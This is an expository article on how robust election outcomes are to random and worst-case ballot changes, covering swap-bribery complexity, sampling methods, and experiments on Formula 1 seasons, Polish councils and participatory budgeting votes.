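In *On the Robustness of Winners*, Boehmer and colleagues left one entry in the table open: whether Borda #Swap-Bribery is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of swaps. They repeated the question in 2021, and it still seems to be open. The recent *Continuous Computational Social Choice* proves that deciding swap bribery is hard under k-approval, but it doesn't settle the counting question for Borda.

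Neither shift bribery result applies to swaps. Shift bribery moves only one candidate, so the number of shifts determines that candidate's final score. With swaps, p might gain all r points or none, and any two rivals can exchange places on any ballot. The count has to include these swaps, even though many of them don't affect who wins.

An algorithm that is fast only for small r would probably have limited practical use. In an election with 100 voters and 10 candidates, even a norm-φ of 0.1 means 225 swaps on average, and a running time that grows exponentially with the number of swaps would be far too long.

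### Drawing random elections

Researchers therefore estimate winning probabilities by sampling altered elections. In their 2021 experiments, Boehmer and colleagues sampled 500 elections at each of 20 distances from each of 800 original elections, 8 million in total.

To draw an election at an exact distance, the computer first needs to know how many rankings and elections lie at every distance. Let V(m, r) be the number of rankings at distance r from a given ranking of m candidates. It follows the rule

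V(m, r) = V(m, r − 1) + V(m − 1, r) − V(m − 1, r − m)

with V(m, 0) = 1 and V equal to zero for impossible distances. For three candidates, this gives the familiar 1, 2, 2 and 1.

The sampler of Boehmer and colleagues then decides how many swaps each ballot gets. If N(n, r) is the number of elections with n ballots at distance r, the first ballot gets i swaps with probability

V(m, i) · N(n − 1, r − i) / N(n, r)

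In the earlier example of two ballots with three candidates each and a total distance of 2, the first ballot gets zero, one or two swaps with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the second ballot gets the remaining swaps.

Finally, the sampler draws a ranking at the chosen distance for each ballot. It inserts candidates into the ranking one at a time, using the numbers V to decide how many others each candidate passes. This makes the passes add up to the chosen distance and makes every ranking at that distance equally likely.

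Mallows noise has no fixed total to reach, so a program can draw each ballot separately without these numbers. For their 2022 experiments, Boehmer and colleagues drew 500 elections at each norm-φ value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

### How accurate are 500 samples?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true probability. With s independent samples, the probability that the estimate for one candidate is off by ε or more is at most

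2 · exp(−2sε²)

For 500 samples and an error of 10 percentage points, the bound for one candidate is 2 · e^(−10), or about 0.009%. Boehmer and colleagues give a limit of 0.1%, which is roughly the bound for all ten candidates together.

Errors smaller than 10 points are much more common. For one candidate at one noise level, the inequality gives these limits with 95% confidence:

| Samples | Largest error, in percentage points |
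|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 |
| 4,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Sampling error can change the measured 50%-winner threshold. A winner whose true probability is 51% will win fewer than half of 500 sampled elections about three times in ten. If this happens at the last noise level before the true probability crosses 50%, the measured threshold will be one step too low. To check this, Boehmer and colleagues repeated some of their 2022 experiments with 4,000 samples per noise level. No threshold changed by more than 0.1, or one step. The thresholds are therefore precise enough to compare groups of elections, but ranking two winners whose thresholds differ by a single step would be risky.

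### Reversals too rare to sample

Sampling estimates the probability only to within a few percentage points, whereas the #P-hardness proofs concern exact counts, which may depend on extremely small probabilities.

In the plurality election with the three workers, for example, about 197 trillion elections lie six swaps away, and p wins in only eight of them. Finding one at random would take about 25 trillion draws on average. After 500 draws, the estimated share of these elections that p wins would almost certainly be zero, which is well within one percentage point of the true share but does not help count the matchings. A worst-case search quickly finds six swaps that make p a winner.

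The same limit applies to ordinary elections. If the winner survives in all 500 samples, the true chance of losing could still be as high as 0.6% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a loss. In the earlier election with 10,000 voters and a lead of 100, reversing 51 random ballots changes the winner with probability 6.5 × 10^−16. A computer that drew a million random samples of 51 ballots per second would need about 50 years, on average, to find one that changes the winner.

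Under plurality and Borda, researchers can use both methods. They can easily compute the exact minimum number of swaps that unseats the winner, and they can estimate the winning probabilities by sampling. Sampling is also straightforward under Copeland and STV, because it only requires finding the winner of each sampled election. Rare reversals are harder to find under these two rules, because the known worst-case methods can take exponential time.

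## What have experiments with ranked ballots found?

In 2020, Boehmer and colleagues tested the winners of 800 artificial elections, each with 100 voters and 10 candidates. In some, voters ranked the candidates at random. In others, voters tended to copy earlier voters, varied around one shared ranking, or ranked candidates by distance, with voters and candidates placed at random points in space. For each election without a tie, the researchers drew 500 altered elections at each of 20 swap distances and recorded how often each candidate won.

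On the scale of the 2020 study, a distance of 0.1 means 4.5 swaps per ballot, or a norm-φ of about 0.2.

### Hidden contenders

Borda winners were usually more robust than plurality winners. The most common 50%-winner threshold under Borda was 0.45, which is close to complete randomness. It occurred in 230 of the 800 elections. Plurality thresholds were spread more evenly, with small peaks at 0.1 and 0.45.

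Boehmer and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a plurality winner has the most first places, and so the most points to lose. The winner can gain a point from a single swap only on ballots where they are second. Under Borda, most candidates are about as likely to gain a point from a random swap as to lose one.

The other explanation is that a plurality election can have a hidden contender, a candidate with too few first choices to win but who is near the top of many ballots. A few swaps can turn those high places into first choices. Three of the elections show how much this matters:

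| Winner | Rival | Effect of random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 17 first choices, average place 4.7 | 8 first choices, average place 3.1 | The rival becomes the most likely winner at a distance of about 0.1 |
| 20 first choices, average place 5.6 | 17 first choices, average place 3.4 | The winner's chance soon falls below 50% |
| 31 first choices, average place 3.4 | 28 first choices, average place 4.4 | The winner's chance stays above 50% until a distance of 0.35 |

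The rival in the top row came seventh in the original count. The winners in the other two rows each led by three votes, but one was much safer than the other.

Across all 800 elections, winners with a plurality lead of 10 votes had thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, or 4.5 to 18 swaps per ballot. Larger leads were more informative, since every winner who led by more than 25 votes had a threshold above 0.2. Even so, in one election with such a lead, swapping 10% of all pairs was enough to give other candidates a real chance of winning. One of the four most successful candidates in that election had started with no first choices but ranked higher on average than the winner.

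Borda leads predicted the threshold better. Winners who led by more than 50 points were very robust, and those who led by about 20 usually remained the most likely winner until the ballots had changed a lot. Leads below 10 points were again poor predictors. In one election, the winner led by 577 points to 575 and fell behind the runner-up at a distance of 0.0125, about half a swap per ballot. In another, the winner led by 707 to 703 and kept a more than 50% chance of winning until a distance of about 0.3.

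Plurality winners were also less robust when there were more candidates. With 20 candidates, most had a threshold of 0.15 or less. The average candidate then has only 5 first choices, compared with 20 when there are 5 candidates, so the gaps between candidates are usually smaller. However, the comparison depends on how distance is scaled, since a distance of 0.1 means one swap per ballot with 5 candidates but 19 swaps with 20 candidates. Borda winners showed the same pattern, but much more weakly.

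### Both measures on the same elections

In an extended version of the experiment, the researchers also computed the smallest number of swaps that would unseat each winner. Under both plurality and Borda, this worst-case number followed the winner's lead closely, much more so than the 50%-winner threshold did.

Under plurality, once enough ballots for an attack rank the winner first and a rival second, more such ballots don't reduce the number of swaps the attacker needs, but they make random swaps more likely to change the winner.

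The same pattern appeared in cycling races, where the researchers treated each stage as a ballot that ranks the riders. In both the 2015 Giro d'Italia and the 1984 Tour de France, the winner had one more stage win than the runner-up and led that rider by a similar number of Borda points. The 2015 winner was robust. In the 1984 race, the rider with the most Borda points had only two stage wins, five fewer than the winner, but won about 40% of the altered elections at a distance of 0.125.

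### Five voting rules compared

In 2022, Boehmer and colleagues compared five voting rules on new artificial elections, again with 10 candidates and 100 voters. They drew the ballots from the Mallows model around one central ranking, generating 500 elections at each of 16 levels of disagreement, from identical ballots to completely random ones. They measured each winner's threshold in norm-φ.

Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners at every level of disagreement, followed by Bucklin, STV and then plurality. Under all five rules, winners became less robust as voters disagreed more. The gap between the rules was largest when the original ballots were completely random. The average threshold was then about 0.2 (about 4.5 swaps per ballot) for plurality and STV, and about 0.4 (about 9 swaps per ballot) for the other three.

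How the researchers broke ties may have lowered the STV figure a little. They used a random order each time they ran the count, and if no candidate won more than half of these counts for the original election, they set the threshold to 0.

Boehmer and colleagues conclude that rules are most robust when they use the whole ballot, because this prevents strong hidden contenders. The earlier election, with 50 ballots a > b > others and 49 ballots b > others > a, only partly supports this. With ten candidates, Borda elects b by 841 points to 450, so b isn't a hidden contender. Copeland also uses the whole ballot, but it elects a, who wins each head-to-head contest by one vote. Any of the 50 voters who rank a first could make b the winner by swapping the two, just as under plurality, Bucklin and STV. Copeland's advantage therefore holds on average over many elections, but not for every winner.

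### When more robustness isn't better

The researchers repeated the comparison after reversing the ranking on each original ballot with a probability of 30% or 50%. At 50%, this splits the voters into two roughly equal camps with opposite views.

Suppose 51 voters rank ten candidates in the order c1 > c2 > … > c10, and 49 rank them in the reverse order. All five rules elect c1, but how safe c1 is depends on the rule:

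- **Copeland:** c2 beats everyone except c1, and loses to c1 by only 51 to 49. If two of the 51 voters swap c1 and c2, then c2 wins.
- **Borda:** c1 has 459 points and c2 has 457, so the same two swaps make c2 the winner.
- **STV:** c1 and c10 share all the first choices, so they will usually reach the last round even after some swaps. To win that round, c10 has to pass c1 on some of the 51 ballots, which takes nine swaps on each.

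At a norm-φ of 0.2, noise reverses the order of c1 and c2 on about 26% of ballots, but that of c1 and c10 on only about 0.05%. c1 and c2 are then almost equally likely to win their head-to-head contest, while c1 will usually keep its lead over c10.

Boehmer and colleagues argue that c1 shouldn't be very robust here, because the result depends only on which camp happens to be slightly larger. On this view, Copeland, Borda and Bucklin do better than STV and plurality because their winners are less robust. A high threshold therefore doesn't always make a rule better.

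The high threshold under STV also depends on the noise model, which almost never moves a voter from one camp to the other. If voters in both camps are certain of their views and the count is accurate, c1's win is as secure as the model implies. But if three of the 51 voters in c1's camp had stayed home, c10 would have won by 49 to 48.

### Formula 1 champions

To get real elections with complete rankings, Boehmer and colleagues used Formula 1 seasons from 1981 to 2018. They treated each race as a ballot that ranks the drivers who finished, and applied that year's points system. The 38 seasons had 15 to 21 races and 20 to 47 drivers each.

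Many champions were fragile. The average threshold was 0.36, and eight seasons had a threshold below 0.1. In 2007, a single random swap unseats Kimi Räikkönen in 20 of 357 cases, and noise that averages five swaps over the whole season unseats him 22% of the time. That is close to the roughly 25% that five separate chances of 20 in 357 would give.

In 1994, Michael Schumacher beat Damon Hill by 92 points to 91. A win earned 10 points, second place 6 and third place 4. Schumacher won eight races, came second in two, and missed or failed to finish the other six. Twelve single swaps involve him:

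| Swap | Number | Change in Schumacher's points |
|---|---|---|
| From first place to second | 8 | −4 |
| From second place to third | 2 | −2 |
| From second place to first | 2 | +4 |

Ten of the 12 therefore make Hill champion. A single random swap usually won't change the champion, because only 7.4% of all swaps involve either driver. But when a swap involves Schumacher, he is much more likely to lose points than gain them.

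The 1994 season was one of six in which the champion's chance of losing was already above 10% at a norm-φ of 0.0025. The scores in this table come from the conference version of the study by Boehmer and colleagues:

| Season | Championship points | Borda points | As noise increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 92, 91 | 570, 647 | The runner-up becomes more likely to win |
| 1988 | 90, 87 | 514, 519 | The runner-up becomes more likely to win |
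| 1981 | 50, 49 | 476, 485 | The top two stay about equally likely |
| 2007 | 110, 109, 109 | 370, 375, 374 | The champion and closest rivals stay about equally likely |
| 2008 | 98, 97 | 302, 287 | The champion stays the most likely winner |
| 2016 | 385, 380 | 437, 425 | The champion stays the most likely winner |

In 1994 and 1988, the runner-up moved ahead at a norm-φ of only 0.0275. The researchers suggest that these champions won more by luck than by merit, while the 2008 and 2016 champions had solid support despite their narrow leads. Borda points predict most of these results. The exception is that the runner-up had a larger Borda lead in 1981 than in 1988, yet only the 1988 runner-up moved clearly ahead.

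The word "luck" seems too strong for 1994. Noise in this experiment reorders the drivers on a ballot but never adds a missing driver. Schumacher can therefore lose any of his eight wins but can't gain a point in the six races he missed or didn't finish. Whether those absences were bad luck or part of his record is a question about the sport, which we can't settle with random swaps.

### Councils and parliaments

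Voters in large political elections rarely rank all the candidates, so the researchers treated each constituency as one ballot that ranks the parties by their results there. A party's plurality score is then its number of seats, and the party with the most seats wins.

They applied this to 1,317 Polish town and city councils elected in 2014, each with 15, 21 or 23 seats. In 124 of them, parties tied for the most seats. Among the rest, the average threshold was 0.78. Only 98 had a threshold below 0.5, and seven of those were below 0.2.

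Ozorków was one of the exceptions. The largest party won five of the 15 seats, and the runner-up won four. The runner-up came second in four of the largest party's five seats. The 15 ballots allow 87 single swaps, and four of these would make the runner-up the largest party, so one random swap does this with a probability of about 4.6%.

Other councils show that the lead in seats can mislead in both directions:

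| Council | Seats of the top two | Borda points | Robustness of the largest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozorków | 5, 4 | 85, 119 | Threshold of 0.22 |
| Wałcz | 5, 4 | 174, 259 | Threshold of 0.1 |
| Księżpol | 6, 5 | 66, 32 | Very robust |
| Oświęcim | 10, 7 | 126, 191 | Loses 10% of the time after about nine swaps |

The largest party in Księżpol was much safer than the one in Oświęcim, although its lead was one seat instead of three.

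The researchers also studied the 12 British general elections from 1974 to 2019. The largest party led by 118 seats on average, and the threshold was at least 0.9 in every election except the two in 1974. In February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. Labour would have lost first place 11.7% of the time after an average of about 13 random swaps among the 635 constituencies. The threshold was 0.07, or about 89 swaps. In October, Labour led by 42 seats and the threshold rose to 0.5.

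Boehmer and colleagues take the change between the two elections as evidence that many voters can change their minds within eight months, and conclude that large numbers of random swaps are realistic. But the change is a poor example of random swaps because it favored one party, while random swaps go in both directions and partly cancel out.

### Constituencies as voters

Treating a constituency as a single voter ignores how close the result was there. In this model, a seat won by ten votes is as likely to change hands as one won by 20,000, although a recount is far more likely to change the first result. The figures for Britain and Poland are therefore a poor guide to how likely counting errors are to change which party is largest.

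A national shift in opinion can also move many seats toward the same party at once, so several of the large British leads might be less secure than their thresholds indicate.

Boehmer and colleagues point out that incomplete ballots can also make a winner look either very safe or very fragile. Most parties don't stand in every constituency, and the noise never adds them where they didn't stand. Suppose x voters rank only c, and x + 1 voters rank d first and c second. Candidate d wins by one vote. The ballots that list only c can't change, so one or more swaps in the other ballots make c the winner.

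The opposite happens if the winner is on every ballot and most rivals are on only a few, because the original winner then remains the favorite even after completely random reordering. Differences in the winner's chance under completely random reordering probably explain part of the difference between politics and Formula 1. If the same three parties stand everywhere, each will come first about a third of the time when the order is completely random. With 20 or more drivers, a champion's chance will usually fall much lower, so it drops below 50% at a lower noise level. The averages of 0.78 and 0.36 therefore don't show that council majorities are twice as safe as Formula 1 titles.

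All swaps of neighbors are also equally likely, but in a race, two drivers who finished a tenth of a second apart could more easily have swapped places than two who finished a minute apart. The researchers suggest making swaps less likely as the time gap grows, but this requires data that isn't available for many elections. They also recommend collecting full rankings from voters at polling stations, which would allow tests of large political elections without treating constituencies as voters.

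### How much does a simple lead reveal?

Boehmer and colleagues found a correlation between the winner's lead and the 50%-winner threshold of 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish councils. In a linear fit, the lead therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation in the threshold in Formula 1 and 23% in the councils.

The Formula 1 correlation might be too low because the points systems changed. A win was worth 9 points in 1981 and 25 in 2018, so the same lead in points means less in later seasons. This wouldn't explain the differences between seasons with the same points system, and it doesn't apply to the councils, where the lead is always in seats.

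A candidate with a large lead can still have a moderate risk of losing. In the researchers' data for 2014, Lewis Hamilton led by 42 points. The data give the final race ordinary points, although it counted double that year. The threshold was high, at 0.4325, but Hamilton's chance of losing already reached 10% at a norm-φ of 0.04. For someone who expects little noise, the chance of losing at the expected level is more useful than the threshold.

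A simple margin can still guarantee that the winner won't change. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) studies elections in which officials add noise to the results to protect voters' privacy. Suppose an election uses maximin, which scores candidates by their worst head-to-head result, and no head-to-head margin is wrong by more than η votes. The winner can then change only if the margin of victory is at most η + 1. For example, if the margin of victory is 50 ballots and no head-to-head margin is off by more than 40 votes, the winner cannot change.

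### Breaking ties by winning probability

Random changes can also distinguish tied candidates. In Jelcz-Laskowice, two parties won seven seats each, but one party's probability of winning fell much faster than the other's as noise increased. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that an authority could break such a tie in favor of the party more likely to win after random changes.

Borda points would be simpler to use than winning probabilities under noise, but the two don't always agree on how tied candidates compare. In Kazimierz Biskupi, two parties tied with four seats each and had similar winning probabilities at every noise level shown, although one had 157 Borda points and the other 105. Of the 800 artificial elections, 94 had a tie under Copeland, and in one of these the tied candidate with fewer Borda points was clearly more likely to win at small swap distances.

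An authority that used this method would have to choose the noise level before the election, since the more likely winner may change as noise increases. It would also have to decide what to do when the probabilities are almost equal, as in Kazimierz Biskupi. In such cases, a coin flip is at least as fair and much easier to explain to the losing party.

### Later comparisons

Most later work has applied these measures to other kinds of decisions. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) finds 50%-winner thresholds for 460 votes on which public projects to fund, and *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* studies worst-case and counting problems for committee elections.

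*Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings* (Boehmer and Boehmer, 2024) is the closest later comparison of random and worst-case changes on the same data. It studies matchings between two groups, such as students and schools, in which each side ranks the other. A matching is stable if no student and school both prefer each other to their current partners. As with plurality elections, finding the fewest swaps that break a stable matching is easy, but counting all the ways to break it is #P-hard.

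Almost every stable matching in the artificial data would stop being stable after a single well-chosen swap, so the worst-case measure was nearly always 1 and could hardly distinguish one matching from another. Robustness to random swaps was also generally low, but it varied a lot, even between stable matchings for the same rankings.

Boehmer and Boehmer also found that they could quickly estimate robustness to random swaps by counting the pairs that were close to preferring each other to their partners. This count predicted the sampled results very well. In a plurality election, the nearest equivalent would be the number of ballots that rank a strong rival directly behind the winner.

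## What changes when a committee or a list of public projects is chosen?

When voters choose a committee or a list of public projects, a change in the votes may replace one winner, several, or all. Researchers therefore measure how much of the result changes as well as how easily it changes. Most of this work uses approval ballots, where the smallest change is to add an approval, remove one, or move one to another candidate on the same ballot.

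Approval voting gives the k seats on a committee to the k candidates with the most approvals. Suppose four voters elect two members, and candidates a, b and c have 3, 3 and 1 approvals. If approvals can only be added, changing the result takes at least two, both for c, which creates a three-way tie. This minimum number of changes is called the robustness radius. The voters could add five more approvals, one for a, one for b and three for c, so there are ten ways to add two. Three of the ten give both to c, so two approvals added at random change the result with probability 30%.

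### How many members can one mark replace?

*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* defines a rule's robustness level as the largest number of committee members that changing one mark can replace in any election. The level is 1 for approval voting because an added mark raises only one candidate's score, and that candidate can replace at most one member.

Satisfaction approval voting gives each voter one point and splits it equally among the candidates that voter approves. Suppose two voters elect a committee of three. One approves a1, a2 and a3, and the other approves b1, b2 and b3. All six candidates get a third of a point, so a1, a2 and a3 form one of the tied winning committees. If the first voter also approves b1, the a's fall to a quarter of a point each and the three b's win. Adding one approval can therefore replace the whole committee. Moving an approval from one candidate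 to another on the same ballot can replace at most one member, because the number of approvals on the ballot stays the same and so only those two candidates' scores change.

Phragmén's rule is designed to give each group of voters its fair share of the seats. All voters earn money at the same rate, and a seat costs one unit. As soon as a candidate's supporters have one unit between them, the candidate gets a seat and the supporters' balances return to zero.

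Under this rule, too, adding one approval can replace the whole committee. Suppose nine voters each approve one of a1, a2 and a3 and one of b1, b2 and b3, in all nine combinations, and a tenth approves nobody. Each candidate has three supporters, so all six become affordable at time 1/3. If the tie-break favors the b's, they win all three seats. Now suppose the tenth voter approves a1, which then has four supporters and wins a seat at time 1/4. This spends all the money a1's supporters have, and they include one supporter of each b. At time 1/3 the supporters of each b therefore have only 3/4 of a unit, while those of a2 and a3 have a full unit, so a2 and a3 win the other two seats. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2022) proves that this can happen for committees of any size.

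These examples all start from exact ties, so a robustness level of k doesn't mean that a typical committee is fragile. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) tested random changes under two rules, GreedyPAV and GreedyCC, in artificial elections with ten seats. GreedyPAV fills the seats one at a time and gives less weight to voters who already have members they approve, while GreedyCC ignores those voters. In elections that place voters and candidates on a line or in a plane, changing 1% of the approvals at random replaced two of the ten members on average, and changing 10% replaced about half.

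Committees were much more stable when the ballots were noisy copies of one shared ballot. Even with 10% of approvals changed, the highest average was just over two replacements. When about 1.3% of approvals changed, breaking ties differently would have kept more of the old members in about a third of cases.

### Why splitting a point makes counting hard

Under both approval voting and satisfaction approval voting, it is easy to find the fewest changes that alter the result. An algorithm can consider each pair of a committee member and a candidate outside the committee. Under satisfaction approval voting, where each voter's single point is split equally among the candidates they approve, the algorithm calculates how much the outsider would gain on the member if an approval were added to each ballot. It then changes the ballots with the largest gains first.

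Counting is also easy under approval voting, because marks for one candidate don't affect the scores of the others. For each possible lowest final score among the committee's members, the algorithm counts the ways to keep every outsider below it. In the example with a, b and c, the committee survives in seven of the ten cases. Its lowest-scoring member ends with a score of 3 in six of those cases and 4 in the other.

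Under satisfaction approval voting, an added approval lowers the score of every other candidate approved on that ballot. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* uses this to prove that counting is #P-complete, again with matchings. In the earlier graph, three workers can do two tasks each. The workers and tasks become candidates for a single seat. For each of the six pairs of a worker and a task that worker can do, one ballot approves both and one filler candidate. Another 24 ballots, each approving one worker or task and two fillers, bring every worker and task to exactly 2 points.

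This six-way tie survives the addition of three marks only if all six scores fall by the same amount. Adding an extra filler to one of the six pair ballots lowers the scores of one worker and one task by 1/12 each. The three marks must therefore go to three ballots that together include every worker and task once, which form a complete matching. There are two such matchings and 53 possible fillers for each mark, so 2 × 53³ = 297,754 of the roughly 832 million ways to add three marks preserve the tie. Dividing the number of ways that preserve the tie by 53³ gives the number of matchings.

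For Phragmén, GreedyCC and GreedyPAV, even finding the fewest changes is NP-hard.

### Choosing projects within a budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. Each project has a cost, and voters usually mark the projects they approve. These are four of the rules for choosing projects:

- **Greedy by approvals** goes through the projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that still fits the budget.
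- **Greedy by approvals per cost** does the same, but in order of approvals divided by cost.
- **Phragmén** works as it does for committees, except that supporters must pay the project's actual cost.
- **The Method of Equal Shares** divides the whole budget equally among the voters at the start. Supporters who can afford a project split its cost equally, and anyone who is short pays what they have left. The rule always buys the affordable project for which supporters pay the smallest fraction of the cost.

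Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, give an example with ten voters and a budget of 10:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | x1, x2, x3, y1, y2, y3 |
| b | 4 | z1, z2, z3, z4 |
| c | 3 | y1, y2, y3 |
| d | 2 | x2, x3 |
| e | 2 | x1 |

Greedy by approvals funds a, skips b because only 3 units remain, and funds c. The four z voters, 40% of the electorate, get nothing. The other three rules fund b, c and d. Under Equal Shares each voter has one unit, so the six supporters of a can't afford it.

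According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), most cities use a greedy rule, but some in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland used Equal Shares between 2023 and 2025. In Aarau, Switzerland, Equal Shares funded at least one project in every district. The greedy rule would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district.

### One voter is enough to make counting hard

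#Flip-Bribery is the problem of counting the ways to flip exactly r approvals so that a given project p wins funding. A flip adds or removes one approval. With m projects and n voters there are "mn choose r" sets of flips, and dividing by this number gives p's chance of funding after r random flips.

Under a greedy rule, project p can benefit from approvals for other projects. Suppose the budget is 10 and p costs 3, but a rival that costs 8 comes first and leaves only 2. If extra approvals move another project that costs 3 ahead of the rival, 7 remains after that project is funded, which is too little for the rival but enough for p.

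*Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* shows that such effects make counting #P-hard under greedy by approvals, even with one voter. Suppose five projects cost 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a sixth, p, costs 40. The voter approves only p, the budget is 48, and cheaper projects go first in a tie. If the voter stops approving p, all the others go first and leave only 24. After two flips, p is therefore funded exactly when the voter has added two projects that together cost at most 8. Four pairs meet this condition: 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. With a budget of 47 the limit is 7, which only two pairs meet. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of pairs that cost exactly 8, which is 2. Counting the sets of k numbers with a given sum is known to be #P-hard, so counting the sets of flips that leave p funded is hard as well.

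If an arbitrary fixed order of the projects breaks ties, even deciding whether at most r flips can get p funded is NP-complete with one voter.

When all projects cost the same, the two greedy rules are identical and the difficulty disappears for them. If the budget pays for ten projects, p is funded exactly when fewer than ten others are ahead of it, so an algorithm can take the projects one at a time and record only the number of flips used and the number of projects ahead of p. The decision problem remains NP-complete under Phragmén and Equal Shares, because the result also depends on which voters still have money.

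The problem is manageable for greedy by approvals when there are few projects, even if their costs differ. The algorithm considers every way to divide the projects into funded, skipped and not yet considered. With m projects there are 3^m ways, which is 59,049 for ten projects but about 7 × 10^23 for fifty. Real votes can have more than a hundred projects, so the researchers used sampling in their experiments.

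### Random noise in 460 real votes

The experiments used a noise model called resampling. At noise level φ, each mark on each ballot stays as it is with probability 1 − φ. Otherwise the model draws it again, with a probability of approval equal to the share of projects that the voter originally approved. (The published formula uses one divided by the number of approved projects, but only the share keeps the expected number of approvals unchanged, as the researchers intended.)

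Suppose a voter approves 5 of 20 projects and the noise level φ is 10%. Each approval disappears with probability 7.5%, and each of the other 15 projects gains one with probability 2.5%. On average, the ballot loses 0.375 approvals and gains the same number, so less than 4% of the voter's 20 marks change.

The researchers applied this noise to 460 elections from Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting data, with 100 samples at each noise level from 0 to 25%. For each level, the table shows how many elections had a different list of funded projects in more than half of the samples at that level or a lower one.

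| Rule | Noise of 25% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by approvals | 77 | 34 | 17 |
| Greedy by approvals per cost | 128 | 67 | 41 |
| Phragmén | 151 | 86 | 47 |
| Equal Shares | 187 | 121 | 75 |

With 100 samples, an estimated probability near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the threshold for a single vote is rough. The differences between the rules are too large for sampling error to explain.

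The list of funded projects changed more often than individual projects lost their funding. On average, more than 95% of the originally funded projects kept their funding under every rule and at every noise level tested. The average was still above 90% in the 257 votes where at least one rule had a threshold of 25% or less. When a list changed, the cause was usually one close decision. Projects that lost their funding tended to be expensive, except under the "greedy by approvals" rule.

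The number of voters, the number of projects and the size of the budget were all poor predictors of robustness under Equal Shares.

### A project two approvals short

The 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, in Warsaw, had the least robust result under greedy by approvals. One project with 268 approvals cost 185,472 złoty, far more than its rivals. Four projects with 269 to 274 approvals ranked just ahead of it and left too little money to fund it, so the rule funded three cheaper projects with 230, 209 and 193 approvals instead.

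The expensive project needed two more approvals to overtake the one with 269. At a noise level of 0.1%, which flips about ten marks in the whole vote, the expensive project won funding in 22.4% of samples. At 1%, which flips about 102 marks, or 0.24% of the total, it won in 52.5%. The project with 209 approvals almost never won funding when the expensive one did, so its chance fell to 47.5% at the 1% noise level. Its funding therefore depended much more on the contest between the other two projects than on its own approvals.

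### Luck, ties and reversals

If a funded project's chance of winning quickly drops below 50% under noise and keeps falling, it looks like a lucky winner, and the researchers think a city might reconsider funding it. One example is the project with 209 approvals in Wrzeciono Młociny. Some projects' chances instead drop to about 50% and stay there. In one vote, projects with 458 and 555 approvals beat projects with 457 and 554, and under noise all four won about half the time. The researchers suggest treating such projects as tied and funding them all if possible.

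As noise increases, some projects' chances of being funded fall and then recover, or rise and then fall. In one vote, the chances of three funded projects all dropped to about 50% at a noise level of 1%. With more noise, one kept falling, one stayed level and one rose again. A city can't distinguish these cases from a single noise level, so it would have to look at the chances across the whole range.

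Apparent luck can also be an effect of the noise model. Resampling moves each project's expected number of approvals toward the average for all projects. This doesn't change the expected order by approvals, but it helps cheap projects with few approvals when the rule divides approvals by cost. In one vote under such a rule, a project with 3,506 approvals and a cost of 563,250 (6.22 approvals per 1,000 units of cost) narrowly beat one with 432 approvals and a cost of 70,000 (6.17). At a noise level of 2.8%, the larger project never won funding and the smaller one won it about 99% of the time.

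If the average project in that vote had 1,000 approvals (an invented figure), noise of 2.8% would change the expected ratios to 6.10 and 6.40. The large project should therefore collapse under this model, so its collapse is weak evidence that it won by luck. The same effect gives greedy by approvals an advantage in the comparison of the four rules.

### Is proportional representation less robust?

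Phragmén and Equal Shares, which represent groups of voters in proportion to their size, had the least robust results, as expected. An extra approval can change who pays for a project, and therefore how much money voters have left for later ones. Under a greedy rule, the result can change only if two projects switch places in the order.

One exception to this pattern is the 2019 vote in Sielce, another Warsaw neighborhood, where nine projects had between 290 and 303 approvals. The result was fragile under greedy by approvals but very robust under the other three rules, because the projects' costs differed a lot.

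The figure for Equal Shares also depends on how a city spends leftover money. According to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average in real votes. In the main experiment, the researchers raised every voter's starting money in steps until the chosen projects went over budget, kept the last list that fit, and spent what remained greedily. With this method, 187 of the 460 votes had a threshold of 25% or less. The number rose to 223 without the greedy step. It fell to 114, fewer than for Phragmén or for approvals per cost, when the researchers instead treated each project as slightly useful to voters who hadn't approved it. How a city spends leftover money thus matters about as much as whether it uses Equal Shares or greedy by approvals.

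Proportional committees can be much more stable if they are chosen partly by lottery. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, 2025) presents rules that draw at random from proportional committees, so that one voter can only slightly change each candidate's chance of a seat.

Proportional rules cannot avoid some sensitivity to single ballots. With n voters and k seats, even a weak form of proportionality guarantees a candidate a seat if n/k voters approve only that candidate. If there are many candidates and all ballots are blank, some candidate's chance of a seat must be close to zero. As n/k voters switch one by one to approving only that candidate, the chance must rise to 100%, so at least one of them must raise it by about k/n. For ten seats and a million voters, that is only 0.001 percentage points. The fast rule by Kehne and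 colleagues has a weaker guarantee, roughly k³/n, or 0.1 percentage points in this example. The main drawback is that chance would decide close cases, which may be hard to explain to a losing candidate.

### How close did the losing projects come?

Boehmer and colleagues proposed telling the people behind each losing project what would have got it funded, such as a lower cost or more approvals. Under proportional rules, the effect of extra approvals depends on which voters give them. In the example with ten voters, Equal Shares funds project e if x2 and x3 also approve it, but not if z1 and z2 do so instead, because z1 and z2 have already spent their money on b.

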